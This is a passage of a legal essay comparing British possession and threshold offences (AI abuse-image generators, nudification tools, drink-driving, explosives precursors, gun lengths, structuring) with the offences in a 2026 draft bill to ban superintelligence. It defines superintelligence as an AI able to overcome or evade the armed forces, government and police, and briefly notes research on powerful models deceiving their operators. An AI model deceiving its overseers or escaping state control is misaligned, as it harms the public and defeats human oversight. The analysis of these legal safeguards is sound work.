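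Possession out of curiosity is a more difficult case. Dinesson (2022), in *(Un)reasonable excuses*, compared section 58 with an explosives offense dating from 1883. Under that offense, a person found with explosives in suspicious circumstances can avoid conviction by showing that he had them for a lawful object, and in *R v Copeland* (2020) a majority of the Supreme Court held that private experiment and self-education could qualify. Dinesson argued for reforming section 58, with particular attention to autistic defendants, whose interests may look sinister to a jury even when they are harmless.

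Many people download AI models to see what the models can do. A "reasonable excuse" defense would let a jury acquit harmless users, but they could not know beforehand whether the jury would find their excuse reasonable. The same uncertainty would make the defense of little use to a laboratory about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

### AI image generators: section 72

Parliament has now applied this kind of offense to AI models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offense to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales that covers AI tools for making sexual abuse images of children. There are similar provisions for Scotland and Northern Ireland. Making or possessing the images themselves is already a crime, including when they are made with AI.

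A person commits the offense by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the definition covers a file of weights. It would also cover a website that lets customers use a model without receiving the file.

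Whether a tool counts as a generator depends on what its maker or adapter meant it for. The offense can be complete without anyone producing an image, and the prosecution does not have to prove that a person who possesses a generator means to use it. Someone who acquires an adapted model out of curiosity therefore still possesses a generator. The defendant's own purpose does matter if the defendant made the generator, because it is difficult to make a thing for a use without having that use in mind.

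The accused can escape liability in several ways, but Parliament has made him prove his defense, within constitutional limits that apply to every reverse burden:

- A person charged with possession can prove that someone sent him the generator without his asking for it and that he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- A person charged with possession or supply can prove that he did not know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect it. This defense does not extend to makers.
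- Anyone can prove that he acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. Members of the intelligence services and people working for Ofcom, the communications regulator, have defenses for their official functions.

Internet companies get more favorable treatment. A company commits no offense if it only carries data for its users, or if it stores their files without knowing what they are and promptly removes or blocks access to any generator it learns about. A cloud provider that unknowingly stored a customer's model would probably be safe under these rules.

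The maximum sentence is five years in prison, far below the life sentence available for preparing terrorist acts. That seems right, because prosecutors need to prove much less about what the accused intended. A company cannot be imprisoned, so the Act also makes a director, manager or similar officer guilty if the company commits the offense with that officer's "consent or connivance". Connivance roughly means knowing about the crime and letting it happen, so an officer who was merely careless is not liable. The offense also applies to British companies that act abroad, so a company could not avoid it by moving its servers to another country.

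Section 72 was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as prospective. It takes effect on a date the government chooses by regulations, and no court has interpreted it.

### Permission to test

A ban on possessing or making something dangerous creates a problem for people who want to make it safer. To test whether its image model will produce illegal images, a developer has to prompt it for them, and if the safeguards fail, the developer has made an illegal image. The government acknowledged in a press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), that criminal liability prevented developers from running these tests.

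The solution is a separate permission scheme, which the Home Office described in its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* when the government put the clauses before the House of Lords in November 2025. Ministers make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and can then authorize particular people to test models without committing the relevant offenses. An authorization may carry conditions and fees, and ministers can suspend or withdraw it. The regulations may also create new offenses, punishable by a fine, for authorized testers who break the conditions.

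According to the press release, the authorized testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. An earlier version of the bill allowed testing only for child abuse images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, explained that the new clauses would extend to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and models that give advice on grooming children. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records one argument made for the scheme in the Lords, that a company could use it to find weaknesses in its models and design out harmful outputs. The government's later factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that the Act includes the testing defense and that the defense can cover possessing generators.

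Authorization by ministers is more useful to a laboratory than a reasonable excuse defense, because the laboratory knows before it starts whether it has permission. It also gives the state some control over how the work is done. The drawback is that the state chooses who may study the danger. A researcher without authorization would have to rely on the narrower defenses in section 72, and might well decide to work on something else.

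A ban on dangerous AI systems would need something similar, probably on a larger scale. Researchers who study how a powerful model might deceive its operators need access to such a model. If possessing one were a crime, authorized testers would be among the very few people who could lawfully have one, and much of the debate would shift to who should be authorized.

### Intimate image generators: section 99

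Section 99 of the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, contains a second offense aimed at AI tools, which works differently from the first. It covers "nudification" tools and others that create fake intimate images of people. The section has been in force since June 29, 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on it.

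A person commits this offense by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply such a tool, but not by merely possessing one. Parliament may have thought possession less serious here because adults can consent to intimate images of themselves, so the tools have some lawful use, whereas a generator of child abuse images has none. The maximum sentence is three years rather than five.

The test of purpose is also more objective. A person makes or supplies a thing for use as a generator if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that he does. A company's sincere claim that it sells a tool for fashion designers does not protect it if its advertising, its customers and the software's behavior all suggest a different purpose. The company has a defense if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make images without the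 subject's consent.

Section 72 contains no such defense. Nobody would accept a company's safeguards as an excuse for deliberately building a generator of child abuse images. But when a tool has both good and bad uses, it makes sense to consider the developer's precautions. A legislature that banned dangerous AI development might therefore find the defense in section 99 more useful than anything in section 72.

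### When the dangerous ability was not the aim

Both offenses depend on what a tool is for, but the most capable AI models are general-purpose. Suppose a company trains an image model on a broad collection of pictures and sells it to advertisers and illustrators, and a user discovers that it can also produce illegal images of children. The question is whether the company made the model for that use or only made a model capable of it.

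Section 72 almost certainly does not cover a model merely because it can produce abuse images. The government's factsheet promises that the section "will not criminalise AI developers" and that its targets are offenders who optimize existing models to produce such images. A factsheet does not bind a court, but the wording of the Act and the testing scheme support the same reading. As the Home Office described it, the scheme allows tests of whether someone "may have" made or adapted a technology for creating prohibited material, and of whether the technology "may be used" to create it. Parliament chose to punish only the first. If the first phrase already covered every model with the ability, the second would have been unnecessary.

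The company would probably avoid conviction even if it had released the model after its own tests revealed the problem. A kitchen knife manufacturer knows that some customers will stab people, but it still makes the knives for cooking. A jury could decide otherwise if the company had advertised the ability or done most of its business with people who wanted it.

Section 99 gives prosecutors more scope. At the start of 2026, users of Grok, a general-purpose AI assistant, used it to digitally undress women and girls, which drew condemnation around the world (Herdale, 2026, *Grok, nudification and addressing online harms to women and girls*). Section 99 was not yet in force, but the case is a good test of it. The developer of such an assistant would say that it had built a tool for writing, programming and answering questions. A prosecutor would answer that if a company keeps offering a feature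 when it knows that thousands of people are using it to undress strangers, a reasonable person would consider that the company is supplying it for that use. Much might depend on whether the "thing" was the whole assistant or only its image-editing feature. The next question would be whether the company had taken all reasonable steps.

The difficulty is worse for superintelligence. If a legislature made it a crime to possess a model "made or adapted for use for" overpowering a government, the offense would cover hardly any AI companies, because few have that aim, even among those that openly want to build superintelligence. A company that truthfully denied wanting superintelligence would fall outside this offense, just as it fell outside the one modeled on terrorism law.

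Changing the words to "made or adapted to be a superintelligence" would extend the offense to companies that announce that goal. But a tool can be made for a use and be bad at it, so an ambitious start-up's weak model would be illegal to possess, while a far stronger model from a company with modest stated aims would be legal. The wording depends on what developers were trying to make, whereas a ban on superintelligence is mostly concerned with what they have made.

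Lawmakers could instead ban models *capable* of the dangerous thing. This would cover a developer that produced the ability by accident, but it creates two problems. First, a general-purpose model can do many things, so lawmakers would need something like the rule in *R v AY* to protect information that is of general use to anybody. If they adopted that rule in full, though, it would exempt the models they were worried about. Second, a model's abilities depend on more than its weights. With better software around it, more computing time or cleverer instructions, the same file can do things it could not do the year before, so its owner could become a criminal without changing it.

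### Weights as contraband

If lawmakers could define the forbidden model, possessing its weights could be the same kind of offense as possessing an image generator. Nothing in the concept of possession rules this out, because weights are information in electronic form, which section 72 already covers, and people can control, copy, hand over and delete them.

Control would usually be easy to prove against the company that trained the model, and harder against others involved with it. An engineer who can download the weights has some control over them, while one who can only send questions to the model probably has none. The company may have rented the computers from a cloud provider, which physically controls the disks but does not know what is on them. Section 72's protection for storage companies would suit this situation well. Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download,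 so thousands of people could possess the same forbidden file, and most of them would have acquired it when it was legal.

Knowledge is the more serious obstacle. Under section 58 the accused must know what kind of information he has, and he can usually find out by reading it. A person who opens a file of model weights sees billions of numbers, which don't show him what the model can do. Even its developer has to run many tests to find out, and the tests can miss things. The defense in section 72 for people who had no cause to suspect the truth would be fair to someone who downloaded a model in good faith. But it would discourage developers from testing, since a company that runs fewer tests has less cause to suspect anything. A legislature could deal with this by requiring tests and punishing companies that skip them.

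A developer that discovered its new model was forbidden would possess contraband from the moment it read the test results. It should have a short period in which to report the model and then delete it or hand it over. This could be modeled on the defense for people who receive a generator unasked and do not keep it for an unreasonable time. It would be more lenient toward a developer that stops than the offense of preparing terrorist acts, under which stopping can at most reduce the sentence.

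In the United States, a ban on possession might also conflict with the Constitution. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person and never leave the house. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the ruling's constitutional reasoning has no real counterpart in Britain. A company charged with possessing forbidden weights might argue that they are speech too, but the ruling concerns possession in a private home, which is very different from a commercial data center.

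Any possession offense would apply late, because the weights of a superintelligence exist only once somebody has trained one. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during a training run, so the offense might apply somewhat before the run ends, but the early copies are of a weaker model. An offense of making the system, modeled on the other half of section 72, would not apply much sooner. Before then, prosecutors would have to charge an attempt and again show that the developer had gone beyond mere preparation.

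A possession offense would be much better at stopping a dangerous model from spreading. A stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original, and a thief, a buyer or a foreign rival could use it without repeating the training. The offense could also apply earlier if the legislature banned possessing the weights of a precursor, meaning a weaker model that it regarded as a step toward superintelligence. The legislature would then have to decide which of today's ordinary commercial models were precursors.

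### Ashworth's objection

Even a clearly defined offense of this type may be unjust. In *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011), Andrew Ashworth, a leading scholar of English criminal law, criticized offenses that punish people for having something because of the risk it creates, without proof that they intended to do anything wrong with it. The harm will usually happen only if the possessor or somebody else later chooses to cause it. Punishing the possessor now holds him responsible for a choice he has not made and may never make, or for someone else's choice.

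The objection has little force against possession with a proved purpose, because the accused has already made the choice. It is much stronger against section 58, under which G was guilty whether or not he would ever have bombed anything. The objection would also apply to convicting a researcher who kept a forbidden model on a disk only to study it.

The best reply is that the risk from some things does not depend much on the owner's good character. A gentle, law-abiding person who keeps a live grenade in his flat can still drop it, and a burglar can steal it. His neighbors can fairly complain that he imposes that risk on them, whatever he plans to do. He could easily have avoided the crime by not having a grenade, or by getting permission if he had a good reason to want one. On this view, the offense punishes him for ignoring a reasonable precaution rather than treating him as a future murderer,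 so the sentence should be modest.

The reply applies only partly to model weights. A stored file does nothing until somebody runs it, so until then the harm still depends on a human choice, as Ashworth says. Theft is a real danger, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. But if a running superintelligence could be dangerous whatever its operator wanted, as supporters of a ban fear, the operator's good intentions would protect other people no better than the grenade owner's do. That would justify a ban on running or building such a system more directly than a ban on storing one.

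The comparison with the grenade also assumes that the owner can recognize what he has. Anyone who picks up a grenade knows roughly what it is and can be blamed for keeping it. The owner of a file is much harder to blame when experts could examine the file for months and still disagree about whether it was forbidden.

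## Crimes defined by a measured limit

A legislature can avoid much of that disagreement by basing the crime on something measurable. A threshold offense is a crime defined by exceeding a measured limit, whatever the accused's purpose. Prosecutors must prove the measurement and any accompanying conduct, such as driving, but not that anyone was harmed or that the accused intended harm. Legislatures differ on how much the accused must have known.

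A training offense with a fixed compute limit would apply whether the developer wanted superintelligence, a better chatbot or more accurate weather forecasts. It would apply equally whether or not a lab admitted to pursuing superintelligence.

### The drink-drive limit

Section 5 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it a crime to drive, attempt to drive or be in charge of a motor vehicle in a public place while over the alcohol limit. The Sentencing Council's *Drink driving* page gives the limits in England and Wales as 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 milliliters of breath, 80 milligrams per 100 milliliters of blood and 107 milligrams per 100 milliliters of urine. A driver with 81 milligrams per 100 milliliters of blood who gets home safely has committed the same offense as one who hits a lamppost. A court can imprison either driver for up to six months and must normally ban them from driving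 for at least a year.

Nobody can get a license to drive over the limit. The only statutory defense is for someone who was in charge of a vehicle without driving it, such as a man asleep in his parked car. He must prove there was no likelihood of his driving while still over the limit. A parallel offense, for driving or being in charge of a motor vehicle with a specified drug above its limit, adds a defense for people who took the drug for medical or dental purposes.

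Ministers can change the alcohol limit by regulations under section 11 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, without a new Act of Parliament. Scotland lowered its blood limit to 50 milligrams in December 2014 through the *Road Traffic Act 1988 (Prescribed Limit) (Scotland) Regulations 2014*. The limit in England and Wales has nevertheless stayed the same since 1967 (Alcohol Change UK, 2026, *New Road Safety Strategy*). In January 2026 the government announced plans to match Scotland's limit (Institute of Alcohol Studies, 2026, *Road Safety Strategy plans to reduce drink-drive limit*) and opened a consultation. A Carlisle publican still opposed the cut in October, arguing that it would hurt rural pubs and that tougher enforcement would save more lives (Irving, 2026, *Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads*). Singapore has the same blood limit as England, and its government proposed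 in July to cut it to 30 milligrams (Sun, 2026, *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*).

Parliament also had to decide at what moment the driver's alcohol level counts. Under the *Road Traffic Act 1972*, the offense depended on the level in the driver's blood when he gave the specimen, which could be well after he had stopped driving. The present offense depends on the level at the time of driving, but courts presume that this level was no lower than the test result, as the AA's *Drink driving law* explains. If a driver gives two specimens of breath, the police must use the lower reading.

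Drivers who cannot dispute the legal limit tend to challenge how their alcohol level was measured. One argued in the High Court that "breath" meant only air from deep in the lungs, while the prosecution said it meant everything a person exhales (judgment, The National Archives website). The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance also covers challenges to the breath-testing machine. These arguments can be technical, but they are much narrower than the question of whether the accused was fit to drive.

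### Explosives precursors

Some chemicals with ordinary uses are also ingredients of homemade explosives. The Poisons Act 1972 lists them and sets a concentration limit for each. A member of the public who imports, acquires, possesses or uses a listed chemical above its limit without a license commits an offense punishable by up to two years in prison. The prosecution does not have to prove that the person meant to make a bomb.

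A person may lawfully exceed the limit with a license from the Secretary of State, which lasts for up to three years. The minister must consider what the applicant wants the chemical for, whether something safer would do, how he will store it and whether he is a fit and proper person to have it. The minister must refuse if there are reasonable grounds for doubting that the purpose is legitimate. Purpose therefore matters under this law too, but the minister assesses it before granting the license, and reasonable doubt counts against the applicant, whereas reasonable doubt about intent at a criminal trial leads to an acquittal.

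The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* adds a second, higher concentration limit. Above the ordinary limit, private individuals may have a listed chemical only if their country offers licenses and has granted them one. Above the upper limit, no country may license them because, according to the preamble, the risk of illicit explosives at such concentrations outweighs the "negligible legitimate use" by the public. Each member state sets its own penalties.

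Both laws treat businesses far more leniently than individuals. The British licensing offense does not apply to people acting for their trade, business or profession, and the European rules let professional users buy restricted chemicals after showing a need for them. This makes sense for chemicals, because farmers and manufacturers use them in large amounts and the main worry is a private person making a bomb at home. A legislature could copy the licensing for AI but not the business exemption, because only companies and governments can afford the largest training runs.

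In Britain the Secretary of State can change a concentration limit by regulations. The European Commission can also change limits, but it must consult experts, adopt a separate measure for each change, and show by analysis that the burden on businesses and consumers is not disproportionate. The European Parliament or the Council then has two months to object. In an emergency the change takes effect at once, and either body can have it repealed afterwards. A member state that has reasonable grounds to think a concentration below the EU limit is dangerous can impose a lower limit in its own territory, although the Commission may later require it to withdraw that limit.

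Lowering a limit may make it illegal for people to keep something they acquired lawfully. The European rules began to apply in February 2021 and gave the public another year to keep and use chemicals they had already bought legally. A government that lowered a limit on AI training would need a similar rule for runs already under way.

Besides the concentration limit, British law requires suppliers to report suspicious transactions in the listed chemicals at any strength, for example when a customer cannot plausibly explain what he wants them for. According to ProtectUK's *Poisons Act 1972* (2022), a police-backed guide for businesses, stricter reporting rules and new duties for online marketplaces took effect in October 2023.

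### Minimum barrel lengths

Section 5 of Britain's Firearms Act 1968 sets minimum lengths for guns. A gun is a prohibited weapon if its barrel is shorter than 30 centimeters or the whole gun is shorter than 60 centimeters, with exceptions such as air weapons and muzzle-loaders. The barrel is measured from the muzzle to the point where the charge explodes, and a folding or detachable stock does not count toward the overall length. Short guns are easier to hide, and length is a simple way to identify them.

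A second limit applies to shotguns. An ordinary shotgun certificate covers only guns with barrels at least 24 inches long, and sawing a barrel below that length is a separate offense with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Possessing a prohibited short gun carries up to ten years, and a court must give an adult at least five unless there are exceptional circumstances. A man who keeps his late father's army pistol in a drawer risks that sentence even if he never intends to fire it.

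Dealers and others can lawfully have such guns with special government authority, and there are narrow exemptions, such as for the humane killing of injured animals. Only an Act of Parliament can change the lengths. Parliament introduced the 30 and 60 centimeter limits in 1997, after a man with legally held handguns killed sixteen children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland.

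### Splitting a transaction to stay under the limit

Any limit gives people a reason to stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. Transactions above $10,000 are legal, but some people divide their cash into smaller amounts to avoid the report. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986.

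Two years later, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, and a casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. When he learned that banks also had to file reports, he bought checks from several banks, each for less than $10,000. A jury convicted him, finding that he knew of the banks' duty to report and had split the money to avoid it.

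In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the majority took this to mean that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting the money was itself a crime. The majority thought people might split deposits for fairly innocent reasons. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week because she feared a tax audit, and someone else might worry that a report would attract burglars or reveal his wealth to a former spouse. The majority also cited an 1873 case about a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more, in which the Court had said that a person could lawfully avoid the duty by writing two $10 checks.

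Justice Blackmun replied for the minority that a person guilty of structuring can hardly complain that he had no warning, because anyone trying to avoid the rules on large cash transactions already knows that the government regulates them.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after *Ratzlaf* because investigators had not usually collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal. People already convicted petitioned the courts to reopen their cases. Congress sided with the minority within the year, removing the word "willfully" for this offense in September 1994. Prosecutors now need to prove only that the accused acted for the purpose of evading the report. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten in aggravated cases, according to the current text in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance*.

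The amended offense still depends on purpose, because people deposit a few thousand dollars in cash every day. Even if a legislature adopts a numerical limit to avoid arguments about intent, prosecutors may therefore still have to prove intent when someone splits an activity into parts. But intent to evade a limit is easier to prove than intent to build superintelligence, because a series of checks for $9,500 each is strong evidence that the buyer was trying to stay under $10,000.

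The alternative is to add the parts together whatever the person's purpose. American banking rules also require a bank to treat several cash transactions in one day as one if it knows they are for the same person. An AI developer might split a long training run into stages, or have a second company continue training from the first company's weights. A rule that counted all the computation behind the final weights would cover both, but it would also cover a small firm that made a minor adjustment to a large model it had downloaded. The legislature would have to decide which contributions to count and who was responsible for the total.

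### Redesigning the product

A manufacturer can also respond to a limit by changing the product. After 1997, British shooters could still buy revolvers with barrels longer than 30 centimeters and a rod fixed to the grip that brought the overall length above 60 centimeters. These guns are lawful with the right certificate, and they are very hard to conceal, so the design changes removed much of the danger the limit was meant to address.

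Redesigning a product to avoid a ban causes more trouble when the new version is still dangerous. Drug laws usually list forbidden substances by name, and a chemist can sometimes alter a molecule just enough that it is no longer on the list but keeps its effect. In 1986, Congress responded by treating a "controlled substance analogue" intended for human consumption as if it were on the list. The statutory definition refers to a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, and to an effect on the nervous system that is substantially similar or greater, or that the seller claims or intends to be.

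Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with powders sold as "bath salts". He marketed them by comparing them to cocaine and crystal meth, but labeled many "not for human consumption", and some labels stated that the product contained no listed drugs or their analogues. At trial he argued that he had not known the law regulated them. The judge told the jury it could convict if he had knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to a controlled drug and meant people to consume it.

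In June 2015 the Supreme Court held in *McFadden v. United States* that this instruction was incomplete. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was and knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the analogue law. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference.

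McFadden had also argued that the statute would be unconstitutionally vague unless prosecutors had to prove that he knew those features. The Court replied that the statute was clear on this point, and that requiring proof of knowledge reduces vagueness in any case. But the statute does not specify how similar a substance must be to a controlled drug to be illegal. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, in its brief in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), complained that appeals courts used markedly different tests of similar structure and that scientists had reached no consensus. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of almost anything people take for its effect on the mind, regardless of its similarity to other drugs, but exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and a few other things.

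A statute could stop AI developers from evading a compute limit by redesigning their systems if it banned any system substantially similar in ability to one trained above the limit, or banned a dangerous ability outright and listed exemptions. Under either approach, courts would have to decide what a particular model can do, which a compute limit alone lets them avoid. A company accused of building an "analogue" could also say, perhaps truthfully, that it had not known its model was so capable.

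### What certainty costs

A threshold offense lets people find out what is illegal before they act, and helps police and courts treat similar cases alike. Some limits are easier to check in advance than others. A gun owner can measure a gun with a tape measure, while a drinker can only guess his blood alcohol level. An AI developer is closer to the gun owner, because it has to plan and pay for its computation in advance.

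The drawback of this certainty is that the law punishes some people who have done nothing dangerous. An experienced driver with 85 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood may be safer on an empty road than a tired novice who has drunk nothing. There are still two good reasons to convict him. Drinkers are poor judges of their own driving, so an exemption for those who felt sure they were safe would cover many who were not. The limit is also easy to obey, since he can take a taxi.

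The first reason applies quite well to AI, since a company that has spent heavily on a model and hopes to sell it may not be the best judge of its safety. The second applies poorly, because abandoning a large training run could mean giving up a valuable medicine or a whole business. This potential loss strengthens the case for licensing, which lets an official approve a run above the limit. It also makes a long prison sentence for a first, harmless breach harder to defend.

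Limits miss dangerous conduct too. The road safety charity Brake says in *Have your say on the Government's road safety strategy consultations* that a driver with between 50 and 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood is six times more likely to be in a fatal crash than one who has not drunk, yet that driver is within the limit in England. Section 4 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* partly remedies this by making it a separate offense to drive while unfit through drink or drugs, whatever the reading. Prosecutors can use the reading in easy cases and prove unfitness in the others. A legislature could likewise add a general offense alongside a compute limit to cover dangerous work below it, but a police officer can see at the roadside that a driver is unfit, and nobody has an equally simple test for a dangerous AI system.

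The analogy with AI is weakest in the relation between the number and the danger. A given amount of alcohol impairs a driver about as much today as it did in 1967, and a 30 centimeter barrel is no easier to hide than it was in 1997. These limits can go unrevised for decades and still work roughly as intended. Training compute has no such stable relation to a model's abilities, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. A limit that was cautious when Parliament set it could permit a dangerous system a few years later, even if nobody broke the law or tried to get around it.

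Road safety researchers can also compare thousands of crashes at different alcohol levels, so governments can set a limit from experience and correct it if it is wrong. A drink-drive limit that misses some dangerous drivers still saves lives. If supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, a compute limit that missed a single system might fail completely, and governments would have no earlier cases to help them work out where to set it.

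## What the 2026 bills would make criminal

The British bill of 2026 would punish people for pursuing certain goals or disregarding certain risks, and the American bill of the same year would ban AI systems because of what they can do. Neither would make it a crime to exceed a set amount of training compute, but a draft treaty that researchers published in 2025 does include a fixed limit on training.

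### What the British bill counts as superintelligence

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write the British bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The campaign group had published the draft by September 7, 2026, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported. Alex Sobel introduced the bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP speak briefly in favor of a new law. An MP needs only a title to introduce a bill this way, and Parliament often prints the text much later, so the published draft is the best guide to what the bill would do. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted when Sobel introduced the bill matches the draft's, except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities".

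Clause 3 of the draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention how intelligent the system is. A program that could only break into computers might qualify if the police could not stop it and the damage was serious enough, while a system that was far better than any human at mathematics but had no other abilities might not. The definition also depends on how well the state can defend itself, so an unchanged model could stop being a superintelligence if the government greatly improved its computer security.

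Clauses 4 to 6 deal with precursors, meaning things that the bill treats as steps toward superintelligence. There are three kinds:

- A precursor *resource* is a measurable input that is essential to building superintelligence. The minister must list compute, in the sense of computing capacity.
- A precursor *skill* is an ability that suggests a system is getting closer to superintelligence as it improves. The minister must list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The system must be able to use the skill independently, but a person who merely follows its directions does not make it any less independent.
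- A precursor *accelerant* is a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The minister must list automated AI research and development.

All three lists start out empty. The minister can add to each by regulation, but ControlAI's draft sets no deadline for doing so. Until the minister makes those regulations, nobody could commit the offenses that depend on precursors.

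### The British offenses

The main offenses in the draft are as follows.

| Clause | Conduct element | Fault element | Closest existing model | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development | Intention | Preparing terrorist acts | Life imprisonment |
| 7(1)(b) | Activities that create a substantial risk of doing so | Reckless disregard | A standalone preparatory offense without further intent | Life imprisonment |
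| 9 | Deploying or operating a superintelligence | Intention | An ordinary completed crime | Life imprisonment |
| 13(9) | Breaking the precautions that the minister prescribes | None stated, but a reasonable excuse prevents liability | A threshold offense, though the rules need not be numerical | A fine |
| 14 | Pursuing a precursor accelerant, such as automated AI research | Intention | Preparing terrorist acts, with a different goal | Life imprisonment |
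| 30 | Disobeying an official order, such as one to stop work | None stated, but a reasonable excuse prevents liability | Breach of an official order | Two years |

Companies that commit the offenses that carry life sentences face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines if they continue offending. The court must also order the forfeiture of model weights, data and hardware connected with the crime, and normally order them destroyed. As drafted, this could include machines that a convicted company only rented.

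#### Intentional development

Clause 7(1)(a) at first looks much like section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006. A company that openly aims to build superintelligence could commit the clause 7(1)(a) offense as early in its preparations as someone preparing for terrorism could commit the section 5 offense.

The clause goes further than the terrorism model because a supplementary rule in clause 7(2) treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Suppose a security firm trains a model to break into its clients' networks so that it can find weaknesses before criminals do. The firm has no interest in superintelligence, but it is deliberately improving a precursor skill, so its staff could face life imprisonment. To prove purpose, a prosecutor would have to show that the firm meant to materially improve the model's ability to break into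 networks, which the firm advertises. The prosecutor would not need emails or investor presentations showing that the firm secretly wanted to overpower the government.

The draft rules out the defenses that the work was meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a sideline to research with another purpose. This creates a problem for safety researchers, who sometimes give a model extra training to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers authorize testing that would otherwise be illegal, but the draft has no equivalent. The draft also binds the Crown, so government researchers would face the same problem.

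#### Reckless development

A developer that did not set out to improve any of these skills could still be guilty under clause 7(1)(b). The prosecution must show a substantial risk that the developer's activities could develop or facilitate superintelligence. It must also show that the developer failed to consider that risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. This is wider than the usual meaning of recklessness, because someone who never thought about the risk can be guilty.

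Clause 8 makes both parts easier to prove. A court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. Models that get better at programming often get better at hacking too, so the presumption could apply to a lot of ordinary commercial development. If the developer had also breached the prescribed precautions in a way connected with the risk, that would establish reckless disregard unless there was evidence to the contrary.

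The court must consider any additional precautions except those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence after someone has built it. The bill excludes those because its purpose is to prevent superintelligence rather than to make it safe. A company therefore could not defend itself by citing the secure facility where it had planned to keep the system.

#### Breaking the precautions

Clause 13 requires the minister to prescribe precautions for AI developers. The precautions must include filtering out training data that would improve precursor skills and making sure that training does not reward those skills. Developers would also have to identify and manage other abilities that are likely to carry over to precursor skills, which could well include programming. Before prescribing the precautions, the minister must give Parliament a statement explaining what dangers they address, how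 each one is supposed to work and what evidence supports it. The minister must then review the statement at least every six months.

Under clause 13(9), breaking these rules without a reasonable excuse is a crime whatever the developer's purpose. Like the drink-drive limit, this lets a court convict without deciding whether the conduct was dangerous on that occasion. But the rules could be much vaguer than a blood alcohol limit, and a developer might not know whether it had filtered its data thoroughly enough. Under the draft, the regulations may include numerical thresholds, but only as evidence that a skill has improved, and not as conclusive evidence.

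#### Automated AI research

Clause 14 creates the simplest of the serious offenses. A person is guilty if they intentionally engage in activities that fit the description of an accelerant. For the accelerant the draft names, this means trying to enable AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone wanted or foresaw superintelligence. A company that automated its research only to save on salaries would be guilty, and its managers could go to prison for life.

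The offense is still easier to avoid than it looks, because a company could have an employee approve each stage of the research in advance. An AI system acts with material autonomy only if it influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage. The draft's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is merely "nominal or perfunctory", but there is no such rule for accelerants, so the company might be protected even if the employee approved a hundred experiments a day without understanding them. A court could hold that approval has to be genuine, but Parliament would do better to say so in the bill.

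Clause 14 also adds little to clause 7, because clause 7(2) already counts pursuing an accelerant as facilitating superintelligence. Clause 14's main advantage is that prosecutors could describe the crime to a jury without mentioning superintelligence.

#### Compute and stored models

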